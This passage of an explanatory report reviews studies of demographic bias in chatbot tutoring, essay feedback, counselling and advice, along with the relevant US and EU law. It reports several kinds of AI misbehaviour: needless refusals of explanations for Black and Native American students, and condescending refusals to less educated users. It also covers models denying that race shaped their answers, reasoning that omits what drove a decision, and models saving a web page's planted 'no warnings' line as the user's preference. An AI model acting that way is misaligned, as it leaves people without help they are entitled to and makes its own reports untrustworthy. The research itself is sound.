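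In a 2024 experiment, Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of newer models found no significant racial gap in lending. Newer training may have reduced the bias, or the results may differ because the audit signaled race only through names, while Bowen and colleagues stated it outright in their main experiment. Running the original mortgage prompts on current models would help show which explanation is right.

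Neither experiment tested what a chatbot tells someone who asks whether to apply for a mortgage. Discouraging someone from applying could do as much harm as a rejection, since a person who never applies can't be approved, and no lender would have a record of the discouraging answer.

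## Tutoring, feedback and study guidance

A chatbot can answer two students correctly and still teach one of them better. Suppose a student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 adds 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and gets 25/3. One tutor asks what would remove the 5 from the left-hand side. Another replies that 3*x* = 15, so *x* = 5. Both replies are correct, but the second does the student's work. A tutor can also miss the mistake, correct it harshly, leave the student with nothing to do next, or move on to a problem that is too easy. An audit that checks only the algebra would not detect any of these problems.

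Models teach differently when they are told a student's demographic group, most clearly in their feedback on essays. There is much less evidence that they do so when they guess the group from a name.

### Five tutors and one simulated student

In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor the same simulated student. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL 7B (a version of Qwen trained further to teach), a 70B DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-5 mini. All of them are small or more than a year old. The full set had 907 math problems and 500 questions each in physics and chemistry. GPT-5 mini got only about 30% of these because of its cost.

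Llama 3.1 8B always played the student, with instructions to act as a struggling, unmotivated eighth- or ninth-grader who makes mistakes and often asks for the answer. A conversation ended when the tutor revealed or confirmed the answer, or after ten turns.

The researchers used three kinds of cue:

- **Explicit labels:** the tutor's instructions included a sentence such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." Other labels gave the student's immigration background, first language (English or another) or family income.
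- **Names:** the instructions gave only a name, which was Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon.
- **Mismatched identities:** the instructions told the student model that it was one gender and the tutor that the student was the other.

In the tests with labels and names, the student model didn't receive the cue, so any systematic difference between the conversations must have started with the tutor.

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each of the tutor's replies on five measures of teaching: whether the tutor spotted the student's mistake, gave away part of the answer, broke the problem into a smaller step, left the student with something to work out, and corrected mistakes gently. Four more measures came from counts, such as the number of turns and the words per turn. Three people labeled 180 replies to check the model's scores, and its agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is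 perfect. The model sometimes gave credit for a question that the tutor had immediately answered itself.

#### The rank-biserial correlation

To compare two groups, the researchers took the tutor's two conversations about the same question, for example one with a "female" label and one with a "male" label, and subtracted one score from the other. They ranked the differences by size, ignoring the sign. They then added up the ranks of the positive differences (*W*⁺) and of the negative ones (*W*⁻), and calculated the rank-biserial correlation:

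*r* = (*W*⁺ − *W*⁻) / (*W*⁺ + *W*⁻)

Suppose the scores on four questions differ by +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.5. Ranked by size, ignoring sign, these differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so *W*⁺ = 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, *W*⁻ = 2, and *r* = 6/10 = 0.6. If every difference favors the same group, *r* is 1 or −1, however small the differences are. If the two rank sums are equal, *r* is 0. Because *r* measures how consistently the differences favor one group, not how large they are, a student might never notice a gap with a high *r*. Zhao and colleagues treat an *r* of 0.10 as large enough to matter.

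#### Labels, names and mismatches

For each tutor, subject and type of label, the researchers averaged the absolute value of *r* over the five teaching measures. The table summarizes the 15 published values for each type of label (five tutors in three subjects).

| Label | Average | Average without DeepSeek | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.281 (DeepSeek, physics) |
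| Family income | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.184 (GPT-5 mini, physics) |
| Immigration background | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.216 (DeepSeek, physics) |
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.193 (GPT-5 mini, physics) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and income. The three largest gaps do involve language or immigration. But on average, the immigration gaps are no larger than the income gaps, and they are smaller than the gender gaps when DeepSeek is excluded. The evidence for language is a little stronger, though it also depends on DeepSeek's results.

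Llama 3.1 8B reacted little to labels. Its average exceeded 0.10 in only 1 of 12 combinations of subject and label, where it was 0.102. But when two names signaled different genders and different ethnicities, as with Michael and Ji-Yoon, it reached 0.205 in physics, the highest value for any tutor in the name test. The test used only four names, so some of this could be a reaction to one particular name, as with Greg Baker in the pain audit.

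Gender gaps were larger with mismatched identities than with matched ones in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For Qwen in math, the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The researchers take this as evidence that the tutor's belief about the student's gender causes the gaps. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time, so the overall pattern is only suggestive.

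TutorRL, a version of Qwen trained to teach better, had smaller gaps than Qwen on some measures and larger gaps on others. In physics, the gap in tone fell from 0.29 to 0.16, but the gap in spotting mistakes rose from 0.15 to 0.21. Gaps related to first language grew in all three subjects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this training redistributes bias without removing it, though the average gap across all labels and subjects fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10. If chance accounts for much of each value, we would expect some gaps to grow and others to shrink after any retraining.

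#### What random labels would show

These averages would be above zero even if the tutors ignored the labels completely. Two conversations about the same question differ by chance, so *r* comes out slightly positive for one measure and slightly negative for another. Dropping the sign makes both positive, and they can no longer cancel out. If *n* is the number of questions on which the two scores differ, the average size of *r* from chance alone is roughly

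0.92 / √*n*

This gives about 0.05 for 400 questions, 0.10 for 85 and 0.21 for 20. Ties don't count toward *n*, so *n* could be far below 500. For example, if a tutor corrects nearly every mistake gently, very few pairs of conversations will differ in tone.

A shuffled-label baseline would show how much of the result could be due to chance. For each question, the researchers would randomly decide whether to swap the "female" and "male" labels on the two finished conversations. They would then recalculate the average. Repeating this thousands of times would show what averages to expect if the labels made no difference. If shuffled labels typically gave 0.10, a real value of 0.12 would be weak evidence of bias. Zhao and colleagues don't report this baseline, though it would require no new conversations.

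Some of the results look like chance. The average gap was smallest in math (0.08), which had the most questions, and larger in chemistry (0.10) and physics (0.13). Many of the largest gaps in physics and chemistry were in tone and in spotting mistakes, which the judge could score only after the student had made a mistake. The tutors also differed in which group they favored. In physics, the first-language label gave an *r* of −0.63 for spotting mistakes with DeepSeek and +0.40 with TutorRL. But chance would rarely produce DeepSeek's average of 0.28 unless the scores differed on only a few dozen questions.

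We can't use the published confidence intervals to tell which gaps are real. The researchers describe them as bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data and should generally narrow as the number of questions grows. But almost every interval extends 0.10 + 0.4 × |*r*| in each direction, however many questions the tutor answered. The tables include an *r* of 0.110 for both GPT-5 mini on 150 physics questions and DeepSeek on 907 math problems, with the same interval, from −0.034 to 0.253.

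No real students took part. Zhao and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to expose students to teaching that might be biased, and they acknowledge that simulated students differ from real ones in the mistakes they make and how they seek help. The benchmark also can't show how a tutor treats a strong student, because it simulates only a weak one.

### Feedback on the same essay

Differences are easier to see in writing feedback. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. It repeated the test on each essay several times, changing only the description of the student.

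When the instructions identified the student as Black, GPT-4o wrote, "Your personal story is powerful!" GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that a girl write about how community service could benefit "girls like us", and Llama 3.1 8B wrote to another, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Feedback from Llama 3.3 70B reminded a Hispanic student to use "standard English spelling and grammar". Feedback from GPT-4o told an Asian student to capitalize "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". White students were more likely to get comments on evidence and argument. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo advised one to avoid "informal language and first-person perspective in an argumentative essay".

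Praise doesn't help a student fix a weak argument. Tan and colleagues link their results to research on human teachers, who tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist.

To measure the pattern, the researchers found the 20 words that most strongly distinguished feedback under each label from feedback under a comparison label or no label. They then calculated these words' share of all words in the feedback, leaving out common words and words specific to the essay topic.

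| Label | Share with no label | Change with this label | Change with the comparison label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 points | n/a |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 points | +0.4 points (white) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 points | +0.3 points (white) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 points | +0.3 points (white) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 points | −0.4 points (male) |

Feedback for a student labeled Black used words such as "powerful", "experience" and "systemic" nearly three times as often as feedback for a student with no label. The change for girls was much smaller. For English language learners, the distinctive words mostly concerned spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Some of this feedback may be legitimate help, but the models also wrote less about evidence and reasoning.

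The percentages describe the size of the pattern but don't independently confirm it. The researchers picked the words that were most common under a label and then counted them in the same feedback, so the label was almost bound to raise the count. The words for race and gender also varied with the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of them were the same for an essay about community service and one about a rock formation on Mars, compared with 63% to 72% of the words for labels such as "low achievement" and "unmotivated".

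The instructions also asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", so the models may have treated the label as a request to use race. A school's software might send such a label with an essay, but a student asking for help would seldom include one. When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Feedback for Black-associated names still contained more of the words associated with the "Black" label. This is a fairer test because the researchers had chosen those words from different feedback.

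In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) studied how gender affected feedback on 600 real student essays from six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a re-run baseline. When they stated the writer's gender, only the GPT and Llama models changed their feedback detectably. Feedback tended to give boys more choice over how to revise and girls more instructions.

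In a second test, the researchers left out the writer's gender and swapped gendered words within the essays. All six models' feedback changed more when male words became female than when female words became male. But many of these words describe other people, such as a woman who fixes her hair in a driverless car. Changing her to a man alters the essay's example, and a model could respond to that change without inferring anything about the writer.

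### Which explanation suits which student

A tutor also has to decide how hard the material should be. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. In one task, a model received several explanations of the same subject, from simple to advanced, and picked the best one for a student described as, for example, "female" or "low-income". In another, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the US school grade needed to read it.

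The results matched stereotypes in some cases but not in others. When choosing between news articles, GPT-4o picked simpler ones for female students than for male students, but harder ones for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones. When it wrote its own explanations, it gave physically disabled students simpler ones than able-bodied students, which matched the stereotype. Weissburg and colleagues count both directions as bias because text that is too hard can hold a student back as much as text that is too easy.

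Some of the written explanations were stereotyped. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with a story about two friends trading apples and oranges, but mentioned international business and investments to a high-income student. The models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the request was in English. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation for "black" and "native american" students more than 90% of the time, compared with under 20% for every other label. Its safety training was presumably meant to prevent discrimination, but refusing leaves these students with no explanation, which is worse than an ill-suited one.

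Weissburg and colleagues report the most bias for income and disability and the least for gender and race. This ranking is hard to interpret because of how they calculated the scores. They subtracted the average for each category of labels and divided by the spread within it:

*Z* = (average level for this label − average level for the category) / standard deviation within the category

Suppose low-, middle- and high-income students get material at average levels of 1, 2 and 3. Their scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the averages were 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the scores would be the same, even though no student would notice the difference. As the formula is written, a high bias score doesn't show that a model gave one group much easier material than another.

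### Advice about college and courses

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six models play an experienced school counselor and answer questions about students in 900 invented cases. Each question, on a subject such as college recommendations, honors classes or discipline, had four possible answers, scored from 1 to 4. The researchers compared 14 labels, such as "low-income student" or "Hispanic male student", with plain "student", and collected 243,000 answers. As in the loan experiments, the person described was not the user.

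Family income had the strongest effect. When the case gave only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabeled student on plans for after graduation, and affluent students scored 0.39 above. That gap of almost a full point is large on a scale that runs from a service job to a professional career. On college counseling, low-income students scored 0.42 below the unlabeled student and affluent students 0.47 above.

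Part of this could be realistic prediction, since money affects who goes to college. But the models also had to judge students' potential, and a family's income is weak evidence of what a particular student can do. A counselor who expects a student to have a less ambitious career might also steer the student toward one.

The results for race again differ from the usual pattern among human teachers. Given only a label, the models rated Black girls 0.37 points higher than the unlabeled student for college counseling, and Asian girls 0.36 points higher. They rated Hispanic boys lower for gifted programs and extracurricular activities. When the case described the student in vague negative terms, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models rated students of every racial group higher than the unlabeled student. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that training may have overcorrected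 for bias.

The average difference from the unlabeled student fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance figures. GPT-5.2 showed almost no bias, with a significant difference for only one of the 14 labels, while Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest gaps by income. DeepSeek Reasoner remained biased even when it had the student's grades.

### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

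*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short first-person bio of the user. One experiment changed only the user's education and country and kept the hobbies and other details the same. The table shows how many of 1,000 science exam questions the models answered correctly.

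| User described in the bio | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bio | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed here, though it fell by two or three points with a different set of less educated users. Llama did worse with every bio than with none, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Much of its loss may therefore come from the irrelevant paragraph before the question.

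Gender also had a small effect. On another test, which asks about common misconceptions, Claude was about two points less accurate for women than for men when their bios differed only in the name.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user bio. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those given to less educated users.

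Another possible explanation is that Claude was answering as if it were the user, as it seems to have done in some of these replies. Asked how to beat inflation, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In another reply, it wrote, "My schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things". The users' bios described a villager and a country boy. If Claude was playing someone who wouldn't know the answer, its mistakes don't show that it decided to give less educated users worse answers. The user would still get a bad answer, but separating the bio from the question more clearly might fix much of the problem.

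The three models are now old, and retests cover only parts of the original experiment. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never refused when the user wrote in an imitation of African American English. This supports the idea that a stated identity can trigger refusals, but the study didn't test educational uses.

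More recent evidence supports the finding on fluency. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the fluency of the English in real requests for writing help and sent the resulting 190,911 versions to 34 open models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and style but didn't copy spelling mistakes. A student who asks for help in simple English may therefore get a simpler essay, whether or not the model guesses that English is their second language.

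### How easier material can hold a student back

In an invented example, Emily and Lakisha start ninth grade equally good at algebra, but their tutor wrongly assumes Lakisha is weaker and gives her easier problems. Over ten weeks, Emily learns ten new skills from challenging problems, while Lakisha learns six because she can already solve most of hers.

The tutor then gives both girls the same test. Lakisha does worse, which seems to confirm that she needed the easier problems. She now knows less than Emily, so even a tutor that saw only the test scores would give her easier work. If both girls learn at the same speed from then on, Lakisha will still be four skills behind at the end of a 30-week school year. If she keeps getting problems that are too easy, she will be 12 behind.

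An audit might not catch unfairness from earlier in a course. If researchers compared students with the same test scores in week ten, they could find that the tutor treated them alike, because the earlier unfairness would already have affected the scores. This also complicates the finding of Adamczyk and colleagues that grades reduce bias. Grades are better evidence than a stereotype, but if a student's grades are low because earlier teaching was too easy, a model that relies on them will continue the disadvantage.

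Many tutors would correct the mistake quickly. A short test on the first day would show that Lakisha is as good as Emily, and a tutor that gives harder problems after a few correct answers would soon reach the right level. Lakisha could also ask for something harder, or her teacher could notice that she was bored. The harm is more likely if the tutor never gives her a hard problem, or if it saves a note that she needs simple explanations and never removes it.

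Weissburg and colleagues cite research in which teachers' biased assumptions about students' abilities hurt the students' performance, so a chatbot's assumptions could plausibly do the same. But nobody seems to have studied whether real students learn less because a chatbot guessed their gender or race. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews 70 empirical studies of language models in education. It reports risks such as relying too much on the model and losing the ability to study independently, but these come from using a chatbot at all and could affect any student.

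A tutoring company could look for the problem in its own records by comparing the first exercises its tutor gave to students with the same entry test score, before the tutor's choices could affect what they knew.

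## Why users cannot see the difference and what the law requires

A person who gets a stereotyped answer sees only that answer. If a chatbot advises Lakisha to ask for a salary of $97,000 and Emily to ask for $98,000, both figures may be reasonable for the job, and neither woman learns what the chatbot told the other.

A user named Lakisha could not reliably detect a difference by asking again as Emily, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. If it recommended seeing a doctor 60% of the time under one name and 50% under the other, she would need nearly 400 answers under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Memories the chatbot had saved about her might also carry over into the chats as Emily and distort the comparison.

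In a survey in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89% of respondents knew that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered bias, and 37% were unsure. People also often miss commercial bias in conversations about products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people, accuracy at detecting this bias ranged from about 3% to 35% across five conditions. People may be more used to looking for commercial bias than for a guess about their race.

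### Asking the chatbot whether race mattered

A suspicious user might ask the chatbot whether a guess about their identity affected its answer. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested this in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) on seven chatbots of the time, with about 120,000 artificial requests. The requests sought recommendations of US universities or of neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others used features of a dialect or mentioned something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities.

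The researchers used government data to find the share of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's group, then averaged the shares. If a chatbot recommends three neighborhoods to a Black user that are 10%, 20% and 60% Black, the average is 30%. For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, stating their race raised this average the most. Mentioning an organization or interest associated with their group raised it less but consistently, and dialect had little effect. The chatbots' default recommendations already resembled those for white users, so white users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race.

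The researchers then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighborhoods recommended to Black users, split by the chatbot's reply. The last column is for requests with no racial cue.

| Chatbot | Said race mattered | Did not say race mattered | No racial cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |
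| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |

Even when these four chatbots didn't acknowledge any influence of race, they had recommended neighborhoods where the share of Black residents was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than in their default recommendations. They usually acknowledged race when the user had stated it, which helps explain the high figures in the first column, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when the cue was implicit. GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users showed no such gap, averaging 11.2% Black students both when it denied using race and when it had no cue.

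Some of the denials may have been true. A chatbot could recommend a neighborhood because the user's volunteer organization works there, without guessing the user's race. Language models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately, so a user can't learn much from either a denial or an admission.

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, retested part of this with seven other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old too. They stated the home buyer's race and asked for zip codes in four US cities. In every city, at least one model steered Black buyers toward areas with more Black residents and white buyers toward areas with more white residents. Adding preferences such as a short commute or a low budget usually increased the number of models that steered, though for Hispanic buyers the direction of the steering varied.

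That study covers the effect of a stated race but not the denials. Implicit cues may have less effect in newer models if those models, like GPT-5.2 in Tonneau and colleagues' audit, seldom recognize a user's race from a name or dialect.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the reasoning can omit what changed the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to make decisions about loans, university admissions and job interviews. They changed one attribute of each applicant and looked for attributes that had a significant effect but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

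Researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected the other. It called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other, and it didn't mention religion in either answer. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

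All the gender effects that the models didn't mention in their reasoning favored women, and all the unmentioned racial effects favored minorities, mostly by 2 to 6 points. These results show that someone who reads a model's reasoning can miss a demographic effect. But the applicants were people described to the model, so the results don't show that chatbots hide stereotypes about their users. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. For example, it wrote that the name Shanice suggested a minority applicant, though in loan cases it also wrote that this was irrelevant.

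Short explanations leave out even more. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) examined 21,143 reasons that models gave for choosing one doctor over another. A doctor's gender and ethnicity accounted for about 3% and 3.5% of what influenced the choice, but the models mentioned each in at most 0.03% of their reasons.

### Information that goes missing

An answer can also harm a user by leaving something out, and the user can't tell from the text that anything is missing. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a user with a gasoline generator and an attached garage asked where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. When the saved memory was neutral, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 333 words and warned that running the generator in the garage could produce deadly carbon monoxide. When the memory included a preference for very short answers without warnings, the model wrote "Under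 an eave or awning."

Cahyono tested how saved preferences about style, not race or gender, affected five models' answers about 100 everyday decisions on matters such as health, money and law. Each decision had two or three facts that the user needed to know, and two other models judged whether the answer included them. One saved line, "Prefers short, simple answers", raised the share of answers missing at least one of these facts from 16% to 64% for Gemini and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. In 78% to 96% of these cases, depending on the model, the answer gave no sign that anything was missing.

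A user can get short answers without asking for them. In one test, a user asked chatbots to summarize a web page with a visible line telling AI assistants to remember that the user wanted no warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this as the user's own preference every time, and their later answers left out a necessary fact 93% and 84% of the time, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were unaffected, so the problem is avoidable.

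Facts about the user's background mattered much less. Cahyono added a memory that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest increase in missing facts was 8 percentage points, which occurred when Gemini had the memory about English as a second language. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The study didn't test race or gender.

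A guess about a user's group could still have a large effect if a model saved it as a preference. When a user said they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers, the models saved a note about it in 78% to 100% of cases. A model that mistook a woman's hedging for anxiety might save a similar note and simplify her later answers, but nobody has tested whether this happens.

The study doesn't show that the omissions led to harm. When another model played the user and made a plan from the answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the memory contained. That model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which a person with a generator might not be able to do. Instructing the models to flag what they left out made most gaps visible, but the answers still lacked most of the missing information.

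### How small gaps add up

The largest average salary gap that Kearney and colleagues found after real conversations was just over $400. Suppose a worker follows such advice and starts on $400 a year less than an otherwise identical colleague. If the employer would have paid the higher figure, both workers get 3% raises, and the gap never closes, the loss over 40 years is

$400 × (1.03⁴⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $400 × 75.4 ≈ $30,200

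This total adds up the dollars lost each year without discounting future pay. Discounted at 3% a year, the loss is $16,000. Either way, the loss is 0.4% of total pay for someone who starts on about $100,000. If the worker changes jobs after five years and the new employer ignores the old salary, the loss stops at about $2,100.

No study has followed people to see whether a chatbot's advice lowered their pay, so the $30,000 figure only illustrates how a gap compounds. If 100,000 workers each started on $400 less, together they would lose $40 million in the first year, and few would have reason to suspect the chatbot.

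### Whether advice can strengthen a stereotype

If chatbots steer women toward safer investments and women follow the advice, surveys and articles will report that women invest cautiously. Later models will learn from those reports and may give women even more cautious advice.

Experiments have found that chatbots give women slightly more cautious investment advice, and Verasight's survey found that some people act on what chatbots tell them about money. But researchers haven't shown that stereotyped advice changes what a group does, or that such a change then affects a later model's advice.

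Even if every link held, the stereotype wouldn't necessarily grow. Suppose that, without chatbots, women would put 10 percentage points less of their savings into stocks than men. If half of everyone follows a chatbot that recommends 2 points less for women, the gap falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it recommends 15 points less, the gap rises to 12.5. The advice widens the gap only if it is more unequal than the choices people would have made without it. If the gap was already narrowing, a chatbot that had learned from older data could also slow that change.

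A shorter version of this process can happen within one person's account. A chatbot mentions a guess about the user, the user doesn't correct it, and the guess stays in memory and affects later answers. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examined how people reacted when a support agent mentioned or presupposed one of eight personal attributes. They mostly didn't correct the agent, and sessions with memory contained about four times as many mentions as sessions without it. Participants had instructions not to state their attributes, which may have discouraged them from correcting the agent, though they still did so sometimes.

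### What the law covers

US discrimination law has two main theories, which Samad and colleagues set out for housing. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, even unintentionally.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact roughly match the two ways a cue can change a chatbot's answer. Giving Lakisha worse advice because the model guesses that she is Black resembles disparate treatment, although it is unsettled whether a model's hidden guess can count as a company's intent. Giving less urgent advice to anyone who hedges, when women hedge more than men, resembles disparate impact. Protection against disparate impact weakened in 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules,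 as the ABA Banking Journal reports.

The US laws on health care, credit and education also apply mainly to particular institutions, and none is a general ban on biased advice.

#### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. This includes most hospitals, since they take Medicare or Medicaid patients. A 2024 rule prohibits covered organizations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex or other protected characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

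The definition is broad enough to include software and even the flowcharts staff use in triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. But the tool must support clinical decisions and be used by a covered organization. A hospital that uses a chatbot to sort patients by urgency would probably have to comply. It is less clear whether the duty to look for protected characteristics would require the hospital to check for guesses based on first names, since a name is not a direct measure of race.

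In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026), including the section on decision tools.

Section 1557 generally doesn't protect someone at home who asks ChatGPT about chest pain. It would apply only if the company behind the chatbot ran a health program with federal funding, and selling subscriptions to the public doesn't count as running one.

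#### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants on grounds including race and sex. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognized a disparate impact test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026.

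Fair-housing and other groups have sued to overturn the change. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they argue that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, which the Bureau denies. They didn't ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, so lenders must follow it for now. The final brief is due on January 12, 2027.

The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than on the impression a consumer gets. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells Lakisha, without mentioning race, that she might prefer to wait a year before applying for a mortgage. The advice contains no statement of intent to discriminate, so it would be hard to challenge as discouragement even if Emily got a friendlier answer.

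If the bank rejected Lakisha's application, it would have to give her specific reasons or tell her how to get them. She has no such right if she decides not to apply, so the earlier advice is harder to notice and challenge.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act usually does not cover a chatbot company's general advice about saving or borrowing, because the company is not a creditor. A company whose chatbot regularly sends users to lenders may be an exception, because Regulation B's main bans on discrimination and discouragement also apply to businesses that regularly refer applicants to creditors.

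#### Education

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education programs. Both laws apply to public schools and nearly all colleges. If a school assigned easier work to girls because a chatbot recommended it, the school could be liable.

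A student who uses a chatbot at home has no similar claim against its maker unless the maker receives federal funds. Selling a chatbot tutor to a federally funded school may not count as receiving them. In *NCAA v. Smith* (1999), the Supreme Court held that collecting dues from federally funded colleges did not by itself bring the college sports association under Title IX. A chatbot company could make a similar argument about its fees. The school would still be responsible for how it used the chatbot.

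Unintentional discrimination is hard to challenge here too. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can't sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act's requirements depend more on what a system is used for than on who receives public money. The Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including judging creditworthiness, deciding school admissions and triaging emergency patients. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight.

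The duties for these listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, to August 2, 2028.

A chatbot that gives general advice, such as explaining how mortgages work or suggesting rest for a sore leg, is not on the Act's high-risk list unless its provider intends it to judge creditworthiness or triage emergencies. The Act requires providers to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI, but not to reveal that an answer changed because of a guess about the user.

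Tutoring may come closer to being covered. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools and colleges, even when the results are used to steer a student's learning. An AI tutor that a school uses to test Lakisha and choose her next algebra problems could therefore be high-risk, but a general chatbot that helps her with the same problems at home probably would not be.

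## When a person's identity should change the answer

Giving everyone the same answer can fail some people. Suppose a man and a woman, both 60, each tell a chatbot that a blood test measured their creatinine at 1.2 mg/dL, and ask whether their kidneys are healthy. Muscles produce creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a high level can mean weak kidneys. Women have less muscle on average, so the same level is more worrying in a woman. The equation now recommended to US doctors puts the man's kidney function at about 69 and the woman's at about 52, and anything below 60 can be a sign of kidney disease. If the chatbot reassured both of them, it would be giving the woman bad advice.

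### The case for using identity

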